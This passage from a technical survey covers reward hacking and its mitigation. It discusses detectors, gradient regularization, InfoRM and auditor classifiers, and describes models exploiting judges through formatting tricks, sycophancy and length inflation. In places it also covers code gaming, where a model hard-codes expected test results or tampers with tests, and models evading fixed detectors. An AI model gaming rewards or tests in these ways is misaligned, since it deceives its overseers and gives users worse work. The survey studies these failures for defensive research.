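where χ² measures how far the two occupancy measures differ. To see why, split the standardised observed reward into r times the standardised true reward and an unrelated remainder. Any false gain must come from the remainder, and a policy can exploit it only by changing how often it visits different states. If r = 0.8, ΔR̂ = 1 and χ² = 0.25, true reward must improve by at least 0.875 standard deviations. If χ² = 4, the bound is −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

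The bound holds for both spiky and smooth corruption, as long as the new policy never enters states that the base policy never visits. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can provide such a guarantee. They trained agents with penalties for departing from the base policy, and the table shows the median true reward at the best penalty strength.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | COVID | Diabetes (thousands) |
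|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Observed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

In the traffic simulation, penalising actions worked almost as well as penalising states and actions together. In the other two environments, penalising actions prevented disaster but did not improve on the base policy.

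Later work on the same environments has also focused on preventing reward hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the observed reward, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies to do well even under the worst true reward that is still correlated with the observed one.

### Newer detectors

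Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for a set of six detectors across 15 environments. The evidence is not sound enough to rely on. The two detectors that contributed most need the true reward as an input, which designers usually do not have. Shihab and colleagues describe hacking as emerging between episodes 200 and 800, but their 15,247 episodes, spread over 15 environments, five algorithms and ten random seeds, come to only about 20 per training run. They also list algorithms designed for a fixed set of actions alongside robots with continuous controls, but do not explain how they combined them. Experts labelled only 2,156 episodes, and the detectors labelled the rest. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and calculate precision and recall from the expert labels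 alone.

A more convincing detector looks for faults in robot simulators. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, found that simulators often threw an object out of its container after the robot had placed it correctly. The benchmark then counted a success as a failure, so the observed reward was too low. Their tool, SimuGuard, checks every physics step and flags an object if, on contact, it starts moving faster than gravity or the robot's touch can explain. It traced these failures to false contacts, in which the simulator reported an overlap of about 2 cm between objects that were not touching. The test works because physics limits how abruptly an object's motion can change, much as the Lipschitz condition limits changes in reward, but the boat in the lagoon breaks no comparable limit.

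Other robot failures also involve no abrupt step. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores a run from eight camera frames. The robot succeeded more often but also opened the wrong drawer more often. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Failure by opening the wrong drawer |
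|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Actual completion of the task | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with edited frames | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer appeared accurate before training, with an AUROC of 0.850 for telling successes from failures. But most failures were easy to recognise because the robot achieved very little. The AUROC was only 0.539 for telling successes from wrong-drawer failures. Comparing the trained policies with a trusted policy would not have helped much, because those trained on Robometer ended about as far from the starting policy as those trained on rewards that did not encourage the error.

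Luo and colleagues could predict the problem from the starting policy's runs. Under training with a KL penalty, the best policy gives each run τ a probability proportional to

π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β),

where π₀ is the starting policy, r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. A type of failure becomes more common if it scores higher than the runs it can replace, even if successes score higher still. This rule predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of their studies.

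The edited frames in the last row of the table come from a method Luo and colleagues use to repair the reward. They redraw each run with every object the instruction does not mention in its original position, then score it again. If the robot opened the wrong drawer, the edited run shows that drawer where it started. Both versions fail the task and should get the same reward, so a drop in score reveals an error.

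The comparison works like a local difference with one specially made neighbour. It can expose an error that all wrong-drawer runs share, because it does not depend on other runs being scored correctly. But the designers must know which objects should not affect the reward.

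## A language-model judge fooled by formatting

When a mathematics problem has one right answer, designers know in advance that decorative formatting should not affect the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a small language model on such problems and used a larger one to judge its answers (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The small model learned to raise its score by formatting its answers rather than getting them right.

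Their explanation applies the assumption behind Spiky CRMDPs to language models. If true reward changes gradually between similar answers, a sharp peak in observed reward is probably false. Their remedy steers training away from sharp peaks without identifying individual false rewards.

### Brackets and new tags

Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, is three times as large. For each attempt, the judge received the problem, the correct solution, and the smaller model's reasoning and answer, and gave a correctness score from 1 to 5. The researchers rescaled this score to between 0 and 2 and added up to 3 points for following the required format, which a program checked.

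The judge's score rose steeply without a penalty to restrain training, while accuracy on test problems peaked early and then fell. The small model had begun to add extra brackets and new HTML tags, the markers that structure web pages. These led the judge to give wrong answers high correctness scores, even though the judge's prompt included the correct solution. Larger judges have similar weaknesses. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o accepted punctuation-only answers up to 35% of the time.

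The gradient norm also rose as the hacking began. This norm is the length of the gradient of the average observed reward, and a large norm means that a small change to the model's parameters could change that average a lot.

### From flat maxima to accurate rewards

The first of the theory's three steps concerns the model's parameters. A maximum of the average reward is flat if no parameter change up to a certain size lowers the average by more than a small amount L̂. At a sharp maximum, a change of the same size could lower it much more. The gradient is zero at both kinds of maximum, but training moves in finite, noisy steps and rarely stays exactly at a maximum. Close to a sharp one, even a small displacement produces a large gradient, so penalising the gradient norm favours flat maxima.

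The second step moves from parameters to answers. A small parameter change shifts the answers a model gives. If this barely affects the average reward, the observed reward must be fairly level around those answers. The proof treats answers as points in a continuous space, with the policy's answers scattered around a mean in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. It also assumes that the slope of the observed reward changes at a rate of at most β. Let D be how far the mean answer can move before the average reward falls by more than L̂, and let Z be the random scatter around the mean. The slope of the observed reward at the mean answer is then at most

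G = L̂/D + βD/2 + β · E‖Z‖.

Call two answers a sharp pair if they are within a distance δ of each other but their observed rewards differ by more than K. If K/δ is greater than G, no sharp pair can lie entirely within a distance r = (K/δ − G)/β of the mean answer. At least one of the two must fall outside, so

P(sharp pair) ≤ 2 · P(‖Z‖ > r).

For example, suppose answers lie along a line and scatter around the mean with a standard deviation of 0.1. Let β = 1, D = 0.5 and K/δ = 1. If L̂ is 0.1, then G is 0.53 and r is 0.47, almost five standard deviations, so sharp pairs almost never occur. If L̂ is 0.3, r shrinks to 0.07 and the upper limit on the probability of a sharp pair is 97%, which is too high to be useful.

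The third step shows that sharp pairs imply an inaccurate reward model. If true reward is Lipschitz with constant L, the true rewards of two answers within δ of each other differ by at most Lδ. Suppose Lδ = 0.5 and K = 2. The logistic function σ converts reward differences into preference probabilities, so people should prefer the better answer at most σ(0.5) = 62.2% of the time. The reward model gives one of the two at least a σ(2) = 88.1% chance of being preferred, so its prediction is off by at least 25.8 percentage points.

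Reward models train on the Bradley–Terry loss, the average of −log(probability the model gave to the answer that people chose). Ackermann and colleagues prove that a reward model's loss exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

2 · [σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² · P(sharp pair).

If 10% of pairs are sharp, the excess is at least 2 × 0.258² × 0.1, or about 0.013. That is small next to 0.693, the loss from predicting 50% every time. Calculating the excess directly from the two probabilities, without the inequality used in the proof, raises the minimum to 0.022.

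The bound can reveal errors but can't rule them out, because a reward model can be badly wrong without any sharp pairs. If the model gives long answers 2 points more than equally good short ones, and the bonus builds up gradually over intermediate lengths, the bound is zero. Yet the model predicts that a long answer will be preferred to an equally good short one 88% of the time, when the correct figure is 50%, and its excess loss on that pair is 0.43.

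The bound also assumes that differences in score translate into preference probabilities. Reward models learn scores with this property, but a judge's score from 1 to 5 may not have it, so the theory applies to the mathematics case only by analogy.

### Gradient regularization

Gradient regularization subtracts a penalty for the gradient norm from the training objective:

J(φ) − γ · ‖∇J(φ)‖²,

where J is the average observed reward, φ stands for the model's parameters and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. Ackermann and colleagues estimate the result from two ordinary gradients of the training loss, which falls as reward rises:

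1. Calculate the gradient g₁ on a batch of answers.
2. Temporarily move the parameters by εg₁, where ε is a small number such as 0.001.
3. Calculate the gradient g₂ at the new position, using the same answers.
4. Restore the parameters and update them with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε in place of g₁.

The correction is larger where the gradient changes more between the two positions. It adds little to the running time because generating answers takes up most of each training step. In one experiment, generating them took 7.4 seconds, and the correction lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

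Unlike a KL penalty, the method lets the model move any distance from its starting version, provided it avoids regions where reward is very sensitive to the model's parameters.

### Reference resets

An older method, reference resets, keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with the current one, here every 200 steps. In theory, this should have the same effect as a weaker penalty. If training finds the best policy before each reset, the first stage gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), the rule that Luo and colleagues applied to robot runs, with β again the strength of the KL penalty. The second stage multiplies this by exp(r/β) again. After k stages, the result is

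π_k ∝ π₀ · exp(kr/β),

which is also the best policy under a single penalty of strength β/k.

In practice, the two were not equivalent. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model in place of true reward. Resets raised the share of summaries preferred to the reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter model. Two of the other three models gained 8 and 16 percentage points, and the third barely changed. Neither a weaker fixed penalty nor one that weakened during training did as well as resets.

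They attribute the difference to the long stretch of training between resets. In a run with the 1-billion-parameter model, the gradient norm jumped after each reset while the reward climbed quickly, then fell once the reward levelled off. The sharpness of the maximum and the training reward model's loss on the policy's current answers fell with it. This is the closest the experiments come to testing the theory. The three quantities moved together, but something else that changes between resets could have caused all three changes.

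### Accuracy and win rates

A program can check the final answers in GSM8K, so true accuracy is available for comparison. The table gives accuracy on test problems after training with either the judge's reward or a reward from the program.

| Training | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
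| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularization | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost almost all its initial ability when trained with the judge and no penalty. Gradient regularization prevented this loss and beat the KL penalty at both model sizes. The smaller model's results are averages of three runs, which varied by only a few points. Ackermann and colleagues report no such spread for the larger model.

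Gradient regularization also helped when a program checked the answers, partly because the model focused less on the easy points for format. But it added only 4.1 percentage points for the smaller model, compared with 20.3 with the judge, so most of the gain with the judge probably came from preventing the exploit. The advantage over the KL penalty is less certain, because nobody tuned the strength of either penalty for these tasks, and a tuned KL penalty might have done better.

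A second experiment used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and did tune the penalties. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1-Nano, a small commercial model, preferred to reference answers.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
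| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization again came first at every size. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with new reward models, gradient regularization did best in two of the three comparisons. Reference resets did best in the third, which had the most accurate reward model.

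These win rates are weaker evidence about reward hacking than the GSM8K results, because GPT-4.1-Nano both supplied the preferences that trained the reward models and judged the final answers. If it favors confident or heavily formatted answers, a policy that produces them will get both higher rewards and a higher win rate.

### Whether the false reward is a spike

Whether the judge's error counts as a local outlier depends on how the distance between answers is measured. Ackermann and colleagues illustrate their theory with a distance based on meaning and not formatting. Under that distance, a wrong answer with extra tags lies next to the same answer without them. The tagged answer is a local outlier because it receives a very different reward from its neighbour, though both deserve the same one. If the distance also takes account of formatting, tagged answers form a region of their own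 and share much the same error, so none stands out from its neighbours.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in the internal space of the model being trained, but they do not compare the rewards of neighbouring answers there. Their evidence for a spike, the rising gradient norm, is indirect because a steep but smooth slope can also produce a large gradient. A more direct test would be to delete the surplus tags, which do not affect whether the answer is correct, and rescore the answer, much as Luo and colleagues rescored robot runs with edited frames.

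The direction of a gradient can also help detect reward hacking. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate the gradient of each answer's probability and keep only its direction. They sort these directions into two clusters and use a language model to inspect 16 examples from each to identify which cluster contains the hacks. On logic and programming problems, the method had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 80%, compared with about 60% for the next best method. It looks for a group of similar hacks, so the hacks do not have to be isolated. But it became less accurate once hacks made up more than 90% of the answers, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size.

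### Correct answers that are spikes

The theory assumes that similar answers deserve similar rewards, but mathematics seems to violate this assumption. If the correct answer is 42, a solution ending in 43 may be almost identical to a correct one but deserve no reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that true reward might be above zero only for one answer in one format.

In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) assume the opposite, that true quality comes in distinct levels. They asked for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner and scored several answers with a widely used reward model.

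| Answer | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Barbora Strýcová | Yes | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Yes | −8.2 |
| Robert Farah | Yes | −19.3 |
| Jack Sock | No | −18.8 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won the women's doubles together, but the scores for their names differ by 6.5 points. Farah's name, a correct answer, scores lower than Sock's, an incorrect one. Viswanathan and colleagues propose grouping scores into levels, so that answers at the same level receive the same reward. This removes false differences between equally good answers but keeps the jumps between levels, which a smoothness requirement would discourage.

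Gradient regularization still worked on GSM8K, where the smoothness assumption is doubtful, possibly because it acts on the average reward over many answers. That average can change gradually even if 42 gets full marks and 43 gets nothing, because a small parameter change usually alters the probability of writing 42 only slightly. The method's success therefore does not confirm that true reward is smooth across answers.

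### Flat regions that are wrong

Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method may favour flat but incorrect maxima. The method could then cause reward hacking, and a low gradient norm would be falsely reassuring. They did not observe this and say they know of no reward found to have such maxima.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from the training data of several reward models. When only one of the two answers used a structured format such as a list, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time. If the answers were otherwise equally good, a reward model that fitted these choices would give structure a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points. Some structured answers may have been better, so part of this bonus could be deserved.

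In tests that changed only one feature of an answer, the reward models' preference for structure was fairly close to people's. So if that preference is an error, comparing the models' choices with people's would not reveal it. But the models exaggerated human preferences about jargon and vagueness.

Other biases are small but widespread. In the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. A length bias that small would rarely create a sharp pair.

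A smooth bias does not always create a flat maximum. If the bonus for length keeps growing, the reward has a slope, and gradient regularization may slow the policy's move toward longer answers. But if an answer gets a fixed bonus for containing a list, the reward levels off once every answer has one, and gradient regularization would do nothing to move the policy away from lists. The AlpacaFarm experiment could not have exposed such a bias if GPT-4.1-Nano shared it, so the lack of observed cases is weak evidence that they are rare.

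Blocking one exploit may also make another more attractive. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty during training. Answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another. They recommend testing answers from the newly trained policy and tracking several features, such as length, confidence and sycophancy. The same tests would show whether gradient regularization had replaced a sharp exploit with a smooth one.

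### Smoother reward models

Other researchers have tried to make the reward itself smoother. The effect depends on what they count as neighbours.

In *TDRM* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the neighbours are successive steps in a chain of reasoning. The reward model learns to give each step a score that predicts the scores of later steps. This reduced the average Lipschitz constant between consecutive steps from 0.333 to 0.274, and the average gap between a step's score and the value estimated from the next step from 0.281 to 0.174.

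*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) applies a similar idea to adjacent tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model processes. For a reward model with 8 billion parameters, the mean squared jump in score between tokens fell from 4.27 to 0.23, while accuracy on complete answers barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.4%. The smoother model's score could still drop sharply at a real mistake, as it did when an answer listing Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. Smoothness within an answer does not prevent two similar answers from ending with very different scores, or a whole group of answers from sharing the same bias.

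Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, compare physical states. Their reward model scores images of a task against a written description of the goal. Reward Lipschitz Regularization adds a training loss for pairs of nearby moments i and j:

Σ [ |r̃ᵢ − r̃ⱼ| / (‖s̃ᵢ − s̃ⱼ‖ + ε) − 1 ]²,

where r̃ and s̃ are the reward and the state divided by their averages over a short window, and ε prevents division by zero. The loss penalises reward that changes too little as well as reward that changes too much. Koussios and colleagues used it only on two simple tasks, balancing a pole and driving a car up a hill, where distance between states has a clear meaning. On the hill task, it brought the learned reward closer to the true one, reducing a standard measure of the difference from 0.311 to 0.233. They note that it cannot rescue a reward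 model that is unable to interpret the scene.

For text, paraphrases can serve as neighbours, so no numerical distance is needed. *reWordBench* (2025) found that rewording text without changing its meaning could make reward models much less accurate. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the loss of accuracy on one group of difficult conversations. This training assumes that answers with the same meaning deserve similar rewards, which is usually true and therefore safer than assuming general smoothness.

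Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, work with image generators. They replace each image's reward with the lowest reward in a small neighbourhood around it:

r_flat(x) = min r(x + u), over all changes u smaller than ρ.

This removes isolated peaks, whether false or genuine, but leaves most of a wide plateau unchanged. On the earlier plateau of 21 false cells, a neighbourhood extending three cells each way would leave the middle 15 showing 11. Kim and Sim found that sharper rewards correlated with lower image quality (−0.80 and −0.67). But they measured quality with two other reward models, so errors shared by all the models would not have appeared.

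Smoothing can also hide evidence of an error. Suppose every cell in a row has a true reward of 6, but one falsely shows 11, and the Lipschitz condition allows a change of 1 per step. The false cell is easy to detect because it differs from its neighbors by 5. If we replace each cell's reward with the average over that cell and the two on each side, five cells show 7 and the rest show 6. The largest error falls from 5 to 1, so an agent has less to gain by exploiting it. But the total error is still 5, and no two cells violate the condition. A designer who wants to find the faulty reward should therefore run the outlier test before smoothing.

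## Exploiting answers inside a reward model's representation

A local outlier test detects almost nothing when it uses a reward model's internal vector as the embedding, even though the model calculates its scores from that vector. A standard reward model's score is linear in the vector: r = w·h + b, where h is the vector, w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. Neighbouring answers therefore get similar scores, even when those scores are wrong, and the local difference largely cancels a linear trend.

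A reward model often represents an answer as a vector of thousands of numbers, but the score depends on only one direction in that space. The answer's position along the other directions may reveal something the score does not. One study uses this information to measure how far an answer lies from trusted answers, and another uses it to train a classifier to recognise exploitation.

### A bonus that grows with length

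Length bias is a well-documented smooth error. Raters often prefer detailed answers, and a reward model can learn from their choices to reward length itself. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and score in a standard reward model. The best correction tested in the paper reduced this only to 0.468.

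Suppose answer lengths have a standard deviation of 150 tokens. In a linear fit with that correlation, ten extra tokens raise the score by about 0.04 standard deviations, too little to make an answer stand out from slightly shorter ones, while 450 extra tokens raise it by 1.6 standard deviations.

Training can exploit this bonus heavily. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that discouraged unnecessary length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8, so the extra length was not needed for the improvement. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Singhal and colleagues, in which a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF. Some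 of that improvement may not have been real, since GPT-4, a common judge in such experiments, also favours longer answers.

Whether a length correction works depends on which answers the test compares. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that estimates how score varies with length and removes the trend. Across all prompts in a set of general instructions, the method reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 over five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. RLHF adjusts a model's choice among possible answers to the same prompt, so the comparison within prompts matters more for training.

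### The information bottleneck

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to make a reward model discard features that do not help predict human preferences. Their model, InfoRM, compresses the internal vector into 128 or 256 numbers, adds random noise to each, and calculates the score from the result with a small network. This step is an information bottleneck. Training maximises the average over human comparisons of

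log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − β · Σ KL(p(s | x) ‖ N(0, I)),

where the sum covers the chosen and rejected answers, x is an answer and s is its compressed vector. N(0, I) is a standard bell-shaped distribution that does not depend on the answer. The first term rewards predicting the raters' choice, and the second charges for the information that the compressed vector keeps.

For one number with mean μ and variance v, the penalty before multiplying by β is ½(μ² + v − 1 − ln v). It is zero if the number is pure noise, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the number instead separates two kinds of answer, with means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 0.25, the penalty is 2.3 per answer. With β = 0.1, the value that worked best, that is 0.46 per pair. Perfect predictions improve the first term by only 0.69 compared with guessing, so the number has to improve predictions a lot to outweigh its penalty.

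InfoRM's bottleneck is less likely to remove a bias that the raters share. If they choose longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing, length helps predict their choices. But models trained with InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than those trained with a standard reward model, which suggests that the standard model was more biased toward length than the raters were.

### Distance from the answers before RLHF

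Miao and colleagues use the compressed vectors to look for reward hacking in four steps:

1. Generate answers with the model as it was before RLHF, and calculate the mean and covariance of their compressed vectors. These answers form the trusted cloud.
2. For each answer from the model in training, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance from this cloud, which allows for the cloud's shape.
3. Compare the result with a chi-squared distribution, which the squared distance follows if the cloud is Gaussian. Flag the answer if a distance this large would have a probability below 0.01.
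4. Calculate the share of answers flagged, called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP).

If training changed nothing, the MOP should be about 1%. This figure is approximate because the researchers also filter the trusted answers to make the cloud closer to Gaussian and apply a transformation to the vectors that makes hacked answers easier to separate.

The experiments covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. Hacked answers consistently lay far from the trusted cloud, while other answers stayed close to it. With a standard reward model, the MOP was low early in training and later rose sharply. Stopping training when the MOP rose gave better results than using a KL penalty.

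Whether hacked answers appear as outliers depends on both the embedding and the distance measure. In a standard reward model's internal space, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers. Even in InfoRM's space, hacked and normal answers overlapped heavily when compared by straight-line distance.

The same distance can serve as a penalty during training. The model then maximises r(x) − γ · D(x), where D is the Mahalanobis distance and γ is a constant, usually 0.1. Miao and colleagues show that this amounts to caution about errors in the reward model. Suppose the score is θ̂·h, where h is measured from the centre of the cloud, and the true weights θ lie in an ellipsoid around the estimated weights θ̂:

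(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ̂) ≤ B.

The lowest score that any weights in this ellipsoid can give is

θ̂·h − √B · √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h),

which is the estimated score minus a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance. The ellipsoid is widest in directions where the trusted answers hardly vary, because comparing those answers provides little evidence about the weights there. The proof assumes a linear score, so it applies only approximately to InfoRM, which uses a small network.

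GPT-4 compared answers from a Llama2-7B model trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty against answers from models trained in other ways. The table gives the first model's percentages of wins, ties and losses.

| Opponent's training | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8 / 29.3 / 10.9 | 65.8 / 27.8 / 6.4 |
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 66.3 / 24.1 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 41.1 / 16.1 |
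| InfoRM alone | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |

On helpfulness prompts, the distance penalty added little to InfoRM alone. It helped more on harmlessness prompts, but a KL penalty did almost as well there.

When other researchers used InfoRM for mathematics, the trained model's accuracy collapsed during RLHF, apparently because it often cut its solutions short and did not give the final answer in the required format (*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, 2026).

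### How GPT-4 labelled the hacked answers

The claim that hacked answers are outliers depends on how the researchers identified hacked answers. GPT-4 compared each answer with its question and labelled the answer as hacked if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request out of caution, or strayed far from the question. One published example answers a question about soil for cacti, then gives instructions for moving a succulent outdoors.

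These labels do not depend on the reward model's score, so a rambling answer counts as hacked whether or not the model overrates it. They also leave out subtler exploits. An answer that agrees with a user's mistake, sounds too confident or is a fifth longer than necessary would normally count as unhacked, so the experiments do not show whether such answers fall outside the trusted cloud.

The test doesn't use reward scores, so the answers it flags are out-of-distribution points rather than local outliers in reward. It could flag an excellent answer that the earlier model couldn't write, and it would miss an answer with a false score in the middle of the distribution.

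### A drift that no single answer reveals

A test on single answers can also miss a small change that affects all of them. Suppose the trusted answers form a standard Gaussian cloud in 10 dimensions, and training moves every answer by half a standard deviation along one axis. The average squared distance from the centre rises only from 10 to 10.25. At the 0.01 level, the test flags answers with a squared distance above 23.2, so the share flagged rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%. In a batch of 1,000 answers, that is about 12 flagged instead of 10, a difference well within random variation.

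The average position of the batch is much more informative. Random variation in the average of 1,000 answers has a standard error of 1/√1000, or 0.032, along each axis. A shift of 0.5 is therefore about 16 standard errors. The corresponding batch test multiplies the squared distance of the average position by the number of answers:

| | No drift | Drift of half a standard deviation | Threshold at 0.01 |
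|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared distance of one answer | 10 | 10.25 | 23.2 |
| 1,000 × squared distance of the batch average | 10 on average | 260 on average | 23.2 |

The test on single answers becomes even less sensitive with more dimensions. Answers would have to move about 3.6 standard deviations along one axis in 10 dimensions, and about 6.3 in InfoRM's 128 dimensions, for their average squared distance to reach the threshold.

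The distance penalty has the same weakness. In 10 dimensions, the half-deviation drift increases the average distance by about 0.04, which lowers the reward by 0.004 points when γ is 0.1. A bias that adds just 0.01 points for the same shift would still outweigh the penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly notes that a model can adopt a sycophantic tone with little effect on the overall KL penalty.

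A batch test can detect such a drift but can't show whether it is bad, because the axis might represent either flattery or clarity. RLHF is supposed to change a model's answers, so a test this sensitive would also flag successful training. Someone would still have to read the answers or measure their quality in another way.

### Training an auditor to recognise exploits

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to distinguish exploiting answers from genuine ones. It tests the classifier on sycophancy, length bias and code gaming, in which a model hard-codes the expected test results or tampers with the tests.

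The method has two stages. In the first, a language model called the Hacker learns to exploit a fixed reward model, while a classifier called the Auditor learns to detect the exploits. The Auditor receives only the reward model's internal vector, which has 4,096 numbers, and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

R + λ log A,

with a KL penalty to keep its language plausible. An answer that the Auditor recognises as an exploit has a low A and earns the Hacker less.

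The genuine examples are answers that people preferred and that also passed a check of true performance on the task. Exploits are harder to identify, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may be good. The method compares each one with a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. It first calculates how far the Hacker's score exceeds the preferred answer's, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers:

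G = max(0, (R_hacker − R_preferred) / |R_preferred − R_rejected|).

It then calculates C, the cosine of the angle between two directions in the internal space. One direction runs from the rejected answer to the preferred answer, and the other runs from the rejected answer to the Hacker's answer. The suspicion score is S = (1 − C) · G.

Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the Hacker's answer 4, so G is 2. If C is 0.9, the Hacker's answer has moved in nearly the same direction as the preferred one, so S is only 0.2 and the answer may simply be better. If C is 0.1, S is 1.8 and the answer is a likely exploit.

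G resembles a local difference in which the neighbour is a trusted answer to the same prompt. The Auditor reached an average AUROC of 0.78 when Beigi and colleagues selected exploits using only G, 0.70 using only C, and 0.82 using both.

In the second stage, the trained Auditor stays fixed and a new model learns from the adjusted reward R · A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. When γ is 2, an answer that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0.73 if A is 0.9, but only 0.04 if A is 0.2. Scores must be positive, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it.

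The table shows how much Llama-3.1-8B exploited the reward after different kinds of training. The sycophancy test checks whether the model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Average length | Code gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| RLHF with KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 tokens | 43.7% |
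| RLHF with InfoRM | 43.7% | 206 tokens | 36.1% |
| RLHF with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |

The Auditor reduced all three problems with little loss of usefulness. Helpfulness was 78.6, compared with 79.2 after ordinary RLHF, and the share of programs that passed held-out tests rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. InfoRM also reduced sycophancy and code gaming, but less than the Auditor did. The GPT-4 labels in InfoRM's own study did not cover either problem.

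A model trained against a fixed detector has an incentive to evade it, as Uesato and colleagues' agents did. Beigi and colleagues expect their Auditor to become harder to evade by competing against the Hacker. But code gaming remained well above its level before RLHF, and the overall rate does not show how much of this gaming the Auditor missed.

### Equal scores in different positions

Beigi and colleagues found that, among answers scoring above 0.85, genuine and exploiting ones overlapped heavily in score but separated in the reward model's internal space. The last row of the table gives the share of all the model's outputs that had moved into a high-reward region beyond the Auditor's boundary as training progressed.

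| | Sycophancy | Length bias | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers with high scores | 32 | 10 | 2 |
| Exploiting answers with high scores | 74 | 109 | 303 |
| Exploiting share of these answers | 70% | 92% | 99% |
| Outputs in the exploiting region | 26% | 40% | 42% |

Answers with equal scores can still form two separate groups in a reward model's representation. Suppose the model's internal vector has two numbers, one for accuracy and one for agreement with the user, and the score is their sum. An accurate answer at (3, 0) and an agreeable one at (0, 3) both score 3. Reward varies smoothly across this plane, so a local outlier test flags nothing. But given several labelled examples near each point, a classifier can easily separate the two groups with a line.

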